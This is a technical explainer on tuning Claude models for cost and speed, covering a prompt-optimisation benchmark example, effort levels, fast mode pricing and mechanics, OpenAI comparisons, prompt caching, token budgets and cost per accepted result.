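The Claude Code command `/claude-api hillclimb` divides a set of test cases into training and held-out cases, tries different settings and uses the failed training cases to choose the next change. Martin used it on a customer-support benchmark, starting with Opus 4.8 at its default effort level, high.

The command first switched to Opus 5 at low effort and removed compulsory tool calls, a fixed reasoning procedure and contradictory rules from the prompt. This did better than the original setup on the training tickets. It then tried Sonnet 5, a smaller model, also at low effort, which reduced the cost further but lowered accuracy. After reading the failed tickets, Claude added rules about where to send requests and a reference to the refund limit, which raised accuracy again.

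| Setup | Accuracy on training tickets | Cost per ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 at low, cleaned-up prompt | 98.9% | 2.6 cents |
| Sonnet 5 at low, before the new rules | 88.9% | 1 cent |
| Sonnet 5 at low, with the new rules | 98.9% | 1 cent |

The final Sonnet 5 setup scored 90.5% on 14 held-out tickets, compared with 78.6% for the original Opus 4.8 setup. The Sonnet 5 setup also cost about a fifth as much, which implies the original cost roughly 5 cents per ticket.

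The sample of 14 tickets is too small to show that the new setup is more accurate. Each ticket is worth about seven percentage points, so the 12-point difference amounts to fewer than two tickets. The scores are consistent with three runs per ticket (38 successes out of 42 against 33 out of 42), but even then a few unusual tickets could have decided the result. The saving is much more certain, because a fivefold difference in cost is unlikely to come from the choice of tickets.

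The example also does not show that low effort beats high. Martin changed the model, the effort level and the prompt together, and the new rules alone raised Sonnet 5's accuracy by ten points on the training tickets. Opus 4.8 might have improved as much with the same prompt. To separate the effects, Martin would have had to run Opus 4.8 with the new prompt at both high and low effort. Martin does not say whether Opus 4.8 had thinking on, which could have affected its score.

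Sonnet 5's accuracy was more than eight points lower on the held-out tickets than on the training tickets. Some of that gap may be chance, but one would also expect a gap after Claude had written rules to fix particular training failures. A company that looked only at the 98.9% training score would expect about one error in 90 tickets, while the held-out score suggests nearly one in ten.

The example gives a company with a similar system good reason to test a cheaper model with a better prompt. Before switching, the company should run the new setup on a few hundred of its own tickets and check serious errors, such as wrongly refused refunds, separately from minor ones.

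### Retesting on a new model

The effort scale differs between models, so a developer who moves from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5 should start at medium and run a new sweep. According to Anthropic, the extra thinking Opus 5.5 does per turn is greatest at xhigh and max, so keeping an old xhigh setting could increase token use more than expected.

The new sweep should include a cleaned-up version of the prompt. When Martin removed the planted instructions after the move to Opus 5.5, the cost fell by another 9% and accuracy rose by about two points. The instructions included two contradictory refund rules, a conflict that no effort level would have resolved and that had led the model to hold back four refunds while it asked the customers to confirm.

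In Claude Code, the name `opus` refers to whichever Opus model Anthropic currently recommends for the user's provider. On Anthropic's own API, it now means Opus 5.5. A script that uses this name can therefore get a new model with a different default effort level after an update. Using the full name, such as `claude-opus-4-8`, keeps the script on the same model until the developer has tested the replacement.

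Rerunning a small set of test tasks is also useful after changes to the prompt, the tools or Claude Code itself. Anthropic tested the word limits of April 2026 for weeks without finding the loss that a broader set of tests later revealed. It now runs a broad set of tests for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and it gradually introduces changes that might reduce intelligence. A developer can do something similar with 20 or 30 familiar tasks. If the results suddenly get worse at the same effort level, the developer knows to look for another cause.

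## Fast mode: speed, price and limits

Developers turn on fast mode by adding `speed: "fast"` to an API request, and Claude Code users type `/fast`. Anthropic states that quality and capabilities are identical at both speeds. Its documentation includes no test scores comparing the two, but the techniques that fast mode probably uses can speed up a model without changing its answers.

### Which work gets faster

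Fast mode shortens only the time the model spends writing, so jobs with long prompts or slow tools gain little. In the hypothetical jobs below, the model writes 50 tokens per second at standard speed and 125 in fast mode, a 2.5-fold speedup that is the most Anthropic promises.

| Job | Reading the prompt and waiting for tools | Total at standard speed | Total in fast mode | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
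| A 5,000-token draft from a short prompt | 2 s | 102 s | 42 s | 59% |
| A 200-token answer about a 150,000-token document | 10 s | 14 s | 11.6 s | 17% |
| A 6,000-token code fix with a slow set of tests | 480 s | 600 s | 528 s | 12% |

The question about the long document is a particularly bad use of fast mode, because the higher price applies to input too. Reading 150,000 tokens costs 75 cents at standard speed and $1.50 in fast mode, and the user gets the answer 2.4 seconds sooner.

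Thinking tokens are output tokens, so fast mode should speed up the reasoning too. With thinking on, a user often waits for the reasoning to finish before the first word of the answer appears. Fast mode can make that wait much shorter even if the time to first token stays the same.

Anthropic recommends fast mode for live debugging, quick rounds of code changes, and work with a tight deadline. It recommends standard speed for long unattended tasks, batch processing and automated build pipelines. Running an overnight job in fast mode costs twice as much, and finishing early has no benefit if the results are not needed until morning.

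### Measured speeds

Independent measurements of fast mode on Opus 4.8 are hard to find. Design for Online's *Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.8 (Fast)*, a page on a website that ranks AI models, gives the price but lists the speed as not reported. The site's page for standard speed shows a best speed of 60 output tokens per second. Multiplying that by Anthropic's claimed maximum speedup of 2.5 times gives an estimate of 150 tokens per second for fast mode.

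Even the figure for standard speed is only a rough guide, because the site updates it every 30 minutes and shows the best result, not the average, for a model that several providers serve.

A developer can measure the gain by sending the same prompts at both speeds, with thinking off, and dividing the output tokens by the time between the first token and the last. The test should run when the application is busiest, since a server's load affects its speed. It should also record the total time for each task, which matters more to the person waiting.

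### Why faster output costs more

A server processes many users' requests together, in a batch. Reiner Pope, who runs the chip startup MatX and previously worked on Google's AI chips, explained the economics in an interview with Dwarkesh, in *Reiner Pope*. In each step, the chips write one more token for every request in the batch. To do this, they read the model's weights from memory, read the stored context of each request, and carry out the calculations. The reading and the calculating can overlap, so a step takes at least as long as the slower of the two:

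time per step ≥ max [ (weights + batch size × context) ÷ memory bandwidth, batch size × active parameters ÷ computing speed ]

Reading the weights takes the same time for one request as for a thousand, so a large batch spreads that time over many users. Pope says serving users without batching can cost a thousand times as much. He estimates that an efficient batch size is about 300 times the ratio of total parameters to active parameters, which are the ones the model uses to produce a given token. For a model that uses an eighth of its parameters for each token, that is about 2,400 requests.

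Each added request means more context to read and more calculations to do, so a bigger batch eventually slows every request in it. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, reading the weights takes 6 milliseconds, reading each request's context adds 0.01 milliseconds, and the calculations never take longer than the reading.

| Requests in the batch | Time per step | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second for all users | Relative cost per token |
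|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 20 ms | 50 | 70,000 | 1 |
| 200 | 8 ms | 125 | 25,000 | 2.8 |
| 1 | about 6 ms | 166 | 166 | about 420 |

Serving 200 requests at once instead of 1,400 gives each user text 2.5 times as fast, but the machine produces only a little over a third as many tokens for the same rent. Serving a single user raises the speed by only another third, and each token then costs about 150 times as much as it does with 200 requests. The remaining 6 milliseconds are spent reading the weights, and paying more cannot reduce that time on the same hardware.

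Measurements on real servers show the same effect. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites tests by Zhuang and colleagues in which the cost was 2.6 times as high with 8 simultaneous requests as with 48.

An operator can also divide the model among more chips so that each has less to read, but this uses each chip less efficiently. Erdil modelled both choices in *Inference economics of language models* (2025), plotting the speed of each request against the cost per million tokens. The fastest ordinary services for two Llama 3 models, at roughly 400 and 150 tokens per second, appeared to be within a factor of two of the maximum speed he calculated to be possible at any price.

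### Guessing several tokens at once

*An Interpretable Latency Model for Speculative Decoding in LLM Serving* (2026) describes another way to speed up writing, in which a small draft model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks all of them in a single step. If the large model accepts three predicted tokens and adds one of its own, it produces four tokens in about the time it normally needs for one.

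The draft model's weaknesses need not affect the answer, because the large model rejects guesses by a rule that preserves its own probabilities for each token. According to *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), the final text follows the same distribution as ordinary decoding, under the method's stated assumptions. Two runs can still differ in wording, as they can at standard speed.

Every rejected guess wastes some computation. This matters little when the batch is small, because the chips spend much of each step waiting for memory and have spare computing power. In a large batch, checking the guesses competes with other users' requests for computing power. *Speculative Decoding: Performance or Illusion?* (2026) reports that one method made a Llama model with 8 billion parameters 1.73 times as fast with one request but only 1.21 times as fast with 128. For coding agents on another small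 model, *AgentSpec* (2026) found a speedup of more than 2.5 times with one request and a slowdown once the maximum batch size exceeded 32.

The pattern has exceptions. In *Efficient Speculative Decoding for Llama at Scale* (2025), the 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained more at large batch sizes, while Llama 4 Maverick, with about 400 billion parameters, gained less. This difference shows how much the gain depends on the software and the workload. Maverick is probably the better guide to a large commercial model.

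### What Anthropic might be doing

Anthropic has not published how fast mode works. It says only that the model runs in a configuration that prioritizes speed over cost efficiency. This could mean smaller batches, more chips per request, more speculative decoding or a combination. Vercel, which resells access to Claude, writes that fast mode on Opus 5 "allocates more compute per request", which is consistent with all of these.

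Pope was asked about a mode with 2.5 times the speed at six times the price, and named batch size as the main factor and speculative decoding as another. In *Two different tricks for fast LLM inference*, Goedecke also concluded that Anthropic uses small batches, partly because they would produce about that ratio of price to speed. The post first compared fast mode to a bus that leaves as soon as the passenger gets on. After a reader objected, Goedecke added that waiting for a place in a batch delays only the first token, and that small batches help mainly because each step takes less time. Goedecke also accepted another reader's suggestion of more aggressive speculative decoding as possible.

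The two techniques also work well together, since a small batch leaves the spare computing power that speculative decoding needs, so it is reasonable to guess that fast mode uses both. Goedecke's argument from the price has weakened since the post appeared, because Anthropic cut the price to a third while promising the same speed.

### From six times the standard price to twice

Fast mode launched on 7 February 2026 with Opus 4.6, at six times the standard price. A 50% discount until 16 February reduced that to three times (Willison, 2026). Prompts above 200,000 input tokens initially cost more, at $60 for input and $225 for output, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. By May, Anthropic charged the same fast-mode rates for prompts of any length.

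| Model | Standard price per million tokens, input / output | Fast-mode price, input / output | Fast mode compared with standard | Surcharge on output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | $5 / $25 | $30 / $150 | 6 times | $125 |
| Opus 4.8 and 5 | $5 / $25 | $10 / $50 | 2 times | $25 |
| Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $8 / $40 | 2 times | $20 |

When Anthropic launched Opus 4.8, it called fast mode "three times cheaper than it was for previous models". The comparison is with fast mode on those earlier models. Fast mode on Opus 4.8 still costs twice as much as standard speed.

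The surcharge for fast mode fell proportionally more than its total price. Customers paid an extra $125 per million output tokens on Opus 4.7 and pay an extra $25 on Opus 4.8, a fifth as much. The surcharge on input also fell to a fifth, from $25 to $5 per million tokens. A 5,000-token answer costs 12.5 cents at standard speed. Fast mode added 62.5 cents to that on Opus 4.7 and adds 12.5 cents on Opus 4.8.

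Anthropic gave no reason for the price cut in its announcement. It may have found a cheaper way to serve the model, gained computing capacity or accepted a smaller profit.

### Access and billing

API customers had to ask for access to fast mode on Opus 4.8, while Claude Code subscribers could pay for it with usage credits, the balance that covers extra usage. Fast mode draws on these credits from the first token, even if the subscriber has plan allowance left. On Team and Enterprise plans, it is off until an organisation owner enables it.

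In Claude Code, fast mode also stays on in later sessions until the user switches it off. Administrators can set `fastModePerSessionOptIn` to make every session start at standard speed, which is useful when people run several sessions at once.

Turning fast mode on in the middle of a long conversation is expensive. Fast mode and standard speed have separate prompt caches, so the server must process the whole conversation again at the full fast-mode input price. With 200,000 tokens of conversation on Opus 4.8, that costs $2 before the model writes anything. In June, Anthropic told Claude Code users that they would pay this only once per conversation, but according to its current guide, each later switch can mean processing part or all of the conversation again without the cache. It is therefore cheaper to turn fast mode on at the start of a task and leave it on until the task is done.

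Fast mode for Opus 4.8 was never as widely available as the model itself. In June, customers using Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry could not use it. Anthropic has since made fast mode easier to get on newer models. According to Anthropic's *快速模式*, the Chinese edition of its developer guide, API customers on the regular paid tiers can use it with Opus 5.5 without applying. Fast mode for Opus 5.5 is also available through Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry.

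### Rate limits and failed requests

Fast mode has its own rate limits, so a customer can run out of fast capacity while standard capacity remains. In June, Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 shared one allowance in Claude Code, so switching between them did not provide more.

Claude Code handles a shortage automatically, while an application on the API has to handle it in its own code.

| Situation | API | Claude Code |
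|---|---|---|
| The customer exceeds the fast-mode rate limit | Returns a 429 error with the time to wait | Continues at standard speed and price, then returns to fast mode after a cooldown |
| Usage credits run out | Does not apply | Continues at standard speed and turns fast mode off in an interactive session |
| The user picks a model without fast mode | Usually returns an error | Turns fast mode off |

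Anthropic's software libraries for the API retry a request up to twice after a 429 error, each time waiting for the time specified in the server's response. According to Anthropic, this wait is typically short. If it is still too long, the developer can set `max_retries` to 0, catch the error and resend the request without the `speed` field. That setting also disables retries after other temporary faults, such as an overloaded server, so the developer has to add those back. The second request can't use the fast-mode cache, so it starts more slowly if the prompt is long.

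A successful response contains a `speed` field that shows which speed the server used. The API does not silently run Opus 4.8 fast-mode requests at standard speed, so the field should read "fast" whenever one succeeds. Anthropic has removed fast mode from Opus 4.6, however, and the API still accepts fast-mode requests for that model with the required beta header but runs them at standard speed.

In Claude Code, an organisation that pays through the API but has no fast-mode access to Opus 4.8 hits the rate limit every time it tries to use fast mode and falls back to standard speed. Users could easily mistake this for a busy period, but the remedy is to request access.

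Developers can't combine fast mode with batch processing or with Priority Tier, under which a customer commits to a certain amount of capacity. The batch restriction makes sense, since a customer who submits a batch has agreed to wait.

Fast mode is scheduled to be removed from Opus 4.8 on 30 November 2026, which can break even programs that handle rate limits correctly. Anthropic's sample code returns to standard speed only after a rate-limit error, so it would probably stop with an error once fast mode is removed. Developers who stay on Opus 4.8 should delete the `speed` field, and Claude Code users should turn fast mode off or switch to Opus 5.5.

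### OpenAI's fast modes

When Opus 4.8 came out, OpenAI had a similar option in Codex, its programming tool. In June 2026, it offered GPT-5.4 there at 1.5 times the speed for twice the credits. Anthropic's stated terms were better, with up to 2.5 times the speed for twice the price.

OpenAI caught up on 30 July, when it renamed its Priority processing service Fast mode and raised the speed for its GPT-5.6 Sol model to as much as 2.5 times standard. Both companies now charge twice their standard price for fast mode. According to OpenAI's *Flagship models*, GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens at standard speed, and $16 and $80 in Fast mode. Opus 5.5 in fast mode costs half as much per token as Astra in Fast mode, but the two companies' tokens may differ in size, and the models may need different numbers of them for the same task.

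The services differ more in how they handle heavy use. OpenAI applies the same rate limit to fast and standard requests. If a customer's traffic grows too quickly, OpenAI may run some requests at standard speed, charge the standard price and report the change in the response. This keeps an application running without special code, but its users may notice the slowdown. Anthropic's API instead returns an error and lets the developer decide how to respond.

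OpenAI also promised some enterprise customers a minimum speed. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* sets a target for GPT-5.6 Sol of more than 80 tokens per second 99% of the time, measured by the median request in each five-minute period. Eligible customers may receive credits if the service misses the target. The guarantee does not cover GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's fast-mode guides give only a maximum speed, which is less useful to a company that has to promise its own customers a response time.

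Customers who need still more speed can use OpenAI's Ultrafast mode. *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) introduced it for GPT-5.6 Sol in August, with up to 750 tokens per second, or as much as 14 times standard speed. OpenAI has disclosed the main technique, which is to run the model on very large Cerebras chips with fast built-in memory. These chips spend less time fetching weights, so they can lower the minimum time per token that limits the gains from smaller batches. On GPT-6.2 Astra, Ultrafast costs three times the standard price until the end of February 2027 and six times from March, the same multiple that Anthropic charged for its first fast mode.

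## Calculating the cost and the wait

Two formulas give the price of a single request and the time it takes:

cost = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

wait = time to first token + output tokens ÷ output tokens per second

Effort and adaptive thinking change the number of output tokens, while fast mode changes only the two prices and the speed. For a job with several requests, the developer applies both formulas to each request and adds up the results, then adds the tools' running time to the total wait.

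### One job at both speeds

Suppose Opus 4.8 reads 50,000 tokens of documents and writes 10,000 tokens, including thinking, at 56 tokens per second. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 4.8 (Adaptive Reasoning, Max Effort) Benchmarking und Analyse von API-Anbietern* lists measured speeds of 56.1 tokens per second for Anthropic's own API, 57.2 for Amazon and 59.1 for Google. Fast mode would reach 140 tokens per second at its advertised maximum of 2.5 times standard speed.

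| | Standard speed | Fast mode on Opus 4.8 | Fast mode at the earlier price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input cost | $0.25 | $0.50 | $1.50 |
| Output cost | $0.25 | $0.50 | $1.50 |
| Total cost | $0.50 | $1.00 | $3.00 |
| Writing time | 179 s | 71 s | 71 s |
| Extra cost per hour of waiting saved | | about $17 | about $84 |

Fast mode saves 107 seconds for an extra 50 cents, or about $17 per hour saved. That is worth paying if a well-paid programmer would otherwise be waiting, but a waste if nobody is. This figure assumes the full speedup. If fast mode were only 1.5 times as fast, the price would rise to about $30 per hour saved.

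Half of the $17 is the surcharge on input, so the cost per hour saved depends heavily on the ratio of input to output. With a very short prompt, the same 10,000-token answer would cost about $8.40 per hour saved. The earlier example of a 200-token answer about a 150,000-token document costs more than $1,100 per hour saved.

The dollar amounts also apply to Opus 5, which has the same standard and fast mode prices as Opus 4.8. On Opus 5.5, the job would cost $0.40 at standard speed and $0.80 in fast mode if the token counts stayed the same.

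The table leaves out the time to first token. Artificial Analysis also reports 21.6 seconds before the first token of the answer on Anthropic's API at max effort, including the thinking. The rest of the wait is the number of tokens in the visible answer divided by the speed. Including the thinking tokens in that division would count the thinking time twice. A 500-token answer therefore takes about 30.5 seconds in total.

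Measurements also vary. Artificial Analysis' *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Claude Opus 4.8 (Max)* lists 63 tokens per second and 29.3 seconds to the first token of the answer. In that measurement, the model wrote faster but began its answer later. At that speed, the writing in the example would take 159 seconds instead of 179.

### Lower effort compared with fast mode

Lower effort also shortens the wait and reduces the cost. The token counts below are assumptions, because Anthropic doesn't publish typical output for each effort level. The input stays at 50,000 tokens.

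| Effort and speed | Output tokens (assumed) | Cost | Writing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower effort, standard speed | 4,000 | $0.35 | 71 s |
| Lower effort, fast mode | 4,000 | $0.70 | 29 s |
| High effort, standard speed | 10,000 | $0.50 | 179 s |
| High effort, fast mode | 10,000 | $1.00 | 71 s |
| Higher effort, standard speed | 20,000 | $0.75 | 357 s |
| Higher effort, fast mode | 20,000 | $1.50 | 143 s |

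A 60% cut in output tokens saves as much writing time as a 2.5-fold speedup. In this example, the user can reduce the time to 71 seconds by paying $0.35 for less work or $1.00 for the same work done faster. The extra $0.65 preserves any quality that would be lost at the lower effort level. Fast mode also shortens the wait at higher effort, so the 20,000-token response arrives sooner than the 10,000-token response does at standard speed.

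### Jobs with several requests

The API doesn't store the conversation between requests, so an agent's software resends all of it at every step. In an example from Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions*, fixing one failing test takes five requests: the model asks for the test file, asks for the code under test, makes an edit, runs the test and writes a summary.

A prompt cache makes this repetition cheaper. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, a million Opus 4.8 input tokens cost $5 without the cache and $0.50 when read from it. Writing them to the cache costs $6.25 for five minutes of storage or $10 for an hour.

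Assume that the first of the five requests contains 20,000 tokens, each later one adds 2,000, and the model writes 400 tokens each time.

| | Without a cache | With a five-minute cache |
|---|---|---|
| Input at the ordinary price | 120,000 tokens, $0.60 | none |
| Written to the cache | none | 28,000 tokens, $0.175 |
| Read from the cache | none | 92,000 tokens, $0.046 |
| Output | 2,000 tokens, $0.05 | 2,000 tokens, $0.05 |
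| Total | $0.65 | $0.27 |

Output accounts for less than a fifth of the cached bill. Halving the output would save 2.5 cents, while finishing in four requests instead of five would save about 3.5 cents. In agent work like this, much of the saving from lower effort can therefore come from fewer tool calls and fewer files in the conversation. A precise starting prompt also saves money. If it names the failing test, the model doesn't have to search for it, and the conversation doesn't carry the search results until the end.

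### Thinking that the user does not see

In a sample response from Anthropic, the model writes 348 output tokens, 312 for thinking and 36 for the rest of the output. At Opus 4.8 prices the output costs 0.87 cents, but counting only the 36 tokens would give an estimate of 0.09 cents. Anthropic doesn't charge for writing the summary of the thinking.

The `thinking_tokens` field shows developers how many tokens the model used for thinking, counting the raw reasoning and not the summary. Subtracting it from `output_tokens` gives roughly the number of tokens in the answer and tool calls. An application that streams its responses, showing text as the model writes it, gets this breakdown only at the end.

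Thinking can also increase the input cost. When thinking is active, the API adds a special system prompt. Thinking blocks from earlier turns also count as input for as long as they stay in the conversation. By default, some models keep the blocks from every turn, while others keep only those from the last turn. If 10,000 tokens of old thinking stay in a cached conversation on Opus 4.8, they add half a cent to the cost of each further request.

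### Changing effort or speed in mid-conversation

Changing the effort level on Opus 4.8 makes the cached messages unusable. In the Opus 4.8 version of Anthropic's three-request demonstration, storing the 3,546 tokens again costs 2.2 cents, while reading them from the cache would have cost 0.18 cents.

The numbers were probably not newly measured on Opus 4.8. A version of the same page for Anthropic's Opus 5 has identical figures, including the lengths of all three answers, and two different models would be very unlikely to produce the same ones. The rule doesn't depend on these figures, since Anthropic states it separately.

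The same change becomes expensive in a conversation of 200,000 tokens. The table gives the cost of processing the existing conversation for the next request, excluding any new input or output.

| Next request on Opus 4.8 | Five-minute cache | One-hour cache |
|---|---|---|
| Same effort and speed, standard | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| New effort level, standard speed | $1.25 | $2.00 |
| First switch to fast mode | $2.50 | $4.00 |
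| Same effort and speed, fast mode | $0.20 | $0.20 |

Lowering the effort at this point adds $1.15 with a five-minute cache. Output costs $25 per million tokens, so the lower level has to save 46,000 output tokens to break even, or 76,000 with a one-hour cache. A user with only a few short questions left would do better to stay at the current level. If the developer explicitly sets the effort to the default, the cache stays valid, because the API treats this the same as leaving the field out.

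The table's figure for the first switch to fast mode is higher than the $2 given earlier because it includes the charge for storing the conversation again.

Later switches can cost money too. Turning fast mode off adds almost no cache cost only when the old standard-speed cache has not expired and the conversation has grown little since the switch to fast mode, though Anthropic's guide to Claude Code sessions describes it as free for the cache. Newer Anthropic documentation also counts automatic speed changes after a rate limit, so a busy period can cause several of these charges without any action by the user.

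On Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and several other later models, developers can change effort through a system message, which keeps the cache intact and removes most of the penalty. Claude Code does this by default on Opus 5.5 for users with a subscription or an API key, but Claude Code users on Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud still lose the cache. Reading 200,000 cached tokens costs 4 cents on Opus 5.5.

On Opus 4.8, changing effort costs least at the start of a session or during compaction, which makes most of the cached conversation unusable anyway. Claude Code asks for confirmation if the user changes the level while the cache is still usable.

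A cache can also expire while the model is writing, because its five minutes run from the start of the request. At 56 tokens per second, the model writes about 16,800 tokens in that time, so after a long high-effort response the next request may have no cache to read. In fast mode, at 140 tokens per second, it writes about 42,000. Martin warns of the same problem with slow tools and subagents. Storing a 200,000-token conversation for an hour costs 75 cents more than storing it for five minutes, but preventing a single expiry saves $1.15.

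### Limits on spending

`max_tokens` caps the output cost of one request. Anthropic suggests starting at 64,000 tokens for xhigh and max on Opus 4.8. At standard speed, writing that many tokens costs $1.60 and takes up to 19 minutes. A high limit adds no cost by itself, because Anthropic charges only for the output tokens the model writes.

`max_tokens` limits the output of each request, not the input or the total output of a job. In a series of tool calls, 20 requests with a limit of 64,000 each could therefore cost up to $32 in output.

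When a response is cut off at the token limit, the API sets `stop_reason` to `max_tokens`. If the model uses most of the limit on thinking, the response may contain little or none of the answer, and the developer still pays for all the tokens generated. A response that stops at 4,096 tokens costs about 10 cents in output, and retrying costs extra.

The thinking count helps the developer choose between the two remedies described earlier, raising the limit and lowering the effort level. If a response to a simple question was cut off at 4,096 tokens and 3,900 of them were thinking, lowering the effort is the better remedy. If the task was a difficult proof, raising the limit is better. Lowering the effort halfway through a long conversation also incurs the cache charge.

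A task budget covers everything the model does in response to one user message, however many requests that takes. According to Anthropic's *Task budgets*, the model receives a running countdown, and its thinking gets shorter as the budget runs down. The minimum budget is 20,000 tokens, and setting a lower one returns an error.

The countdown counts each token once, unlike the bill. In Anthropic's example, the model has 100,000 tokens to check a program for security problems.

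| Request | Input sent | New tokens counted | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 20 | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| 2 | about 7,800 | 6,800 | 88,200 |
| 3 | about 13,000 | 7,200 | 81,000 |

The job uses 19,000 tokens of the budget. Without a cache, it would cost about 48 cents at Opus 4.8 prices, with 37.5 cents for 15,000 output tokens and 10.4 cents for input. A token budget doesn't fix the cost, because it counts output and tool results equally even though 100,000 output tokens cost $2.50 and the same number of tool-result tokens cost $0.50 the first time the model reads them.

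The model can exceed a task budget, for example to avoid stopping halfway through an action, so neither control guarantees a maximum bill for a whole job. A developer who needs a firm limit has to add up the usage after each response and stop sending requests when the total reaches it.

Anthropic recommends choosing a task budget by running a sample of tasks without one and starting near the 99th percentile of their token use, the amount that only one task in a hundred exceeds. The developer should then set the budget once and let the server count down, because changing the number between requests also invalidates the cache. Task budgets are in beta on Opus 4.8 through the API and don't work in Claude Code or Cowork.

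### What this means for subscribers

Subscribers pay a fixed fee, so a larger response mainly makes them reach their usage limit sooner. In claude.ai and Cowork, Anthropic measures this limit in tokens, including those in prompts, files, thinking and answers. Every request in a Claude Code session also counts toward the plan's limit.

Anthropic's explanation doesn't give the weights for input and output tokens, so it's hard to predict how many more tasks a subscriber could do at lower effort. In the earlier example, lower effort reduces the total from 60,000 tokens to 54,000. If all tokens counted equally, a subscriber could do about 11% more such tasks within the limit. If Anthropic weighted them by price, the increase would be about 43%. With a large attached document, the increase would be closer to the lower estimate, because lower effort doesn't reduce the number of tokens in the document.

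Fast mode costs subscribers more than the price difference between the two speeds. It draws on usage credits even when the plan has allowance left, so a Claude Code user who would otherwise have used that allowance pays the full $1.00 for the example job rather than the extra 50 cents. That is about $34 per hour of waiting saved. In return, fast mode uses none of the plan's allowance, which has some value to a user who would have reached the limit.

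### Cost per accepted result

A cheap response that someone has to reject is not a saving. UT Austin's *Optimize cost per accepted result*, a set of slides, recommends this measure:

cost per accepted result = (API + tools + queueing + human review + rework) ÷ number of results that pass

The example below applies it to 100 of the 50,000-token jobs, and all the rates are assumed. High effort produces 90 acceptable results and lower effort produces 80. Reviewing each result costs $2 of someone's time, and each rejected result costs another $10. The last column adds the writing time at $60 per hour, for a person who can do nothing else while waiting.

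| Effort and speed | API cost for 100 jobs | Cost per accepted result, nobody waiting | Cost per accepted result, someone waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, standard | $50 | $3.89 | $7.20 |
| High, fast | $100 | $4.44 | $5.77 |
| Lower, standard | $35 | $5.44 | $6.93 |
| Lower, fast | $70 | $5.88 | $6.47 |

Lower effort cuts the API bill by 30%, but when nobody is waiting, it raises the cost of each accepted result by 40%. High effort at standard speed is cheapest for unattended work, while high effort in fast mode is cheapest when a person is waiting, even though it has the largest API bill.

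With these review and failure costs, lower effort at standard speed is worthwhile for unattended work only if the acceptance rate falls by about one percentage point or less. If a program could check the results for free and failures did no harm, lower effort would be cheaper as long as more than 63 of the 100 results passed. The cost of a mistake therefore matters much more here than the 15 cents saved on each request.

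A developer can also choose the level for each job. In UT Austin's example for reviewing code, a stronger model at high effort handles changes to login and access controls, changes of more than 500 lines, and code in programming languages the team hasn't tested. A faster model at low effort handles the rest. The example requires at least 100 test cases for each group, a minimum acceptance rate and a limit on missed problems. Each review is a separate conversation, so using different levels for different reviews doesn't break a cache partway through.

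Another approach is to try the cheaper option first and rerun only the failures with the more expensive one. The slides describe a project that first ran a strong model on 2,077 images, which its owner recalls cost more than $100. The revised design starts with a cheaper model and calls the strong one only if the description lacks structure, such as a table with at least three rows. In a benchmark, 116 of 120 descriptions from the cheaper model passed. But this check tests only the output's form, so a neat table with the wrong numbers would pass.

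Running all 100 jobs at lower effort first costs $35, and repeating the 20 failures at high effort costs another $10. If the second attempt succeeds on ten of them, the developer gets the same 90 acceptable results for $45 instead of $50. This saving depends on having a free and reliable way to detect failures. One missed failure that takes more than $5 of someone's time to repair would cancel the saving on all 100 jobs.
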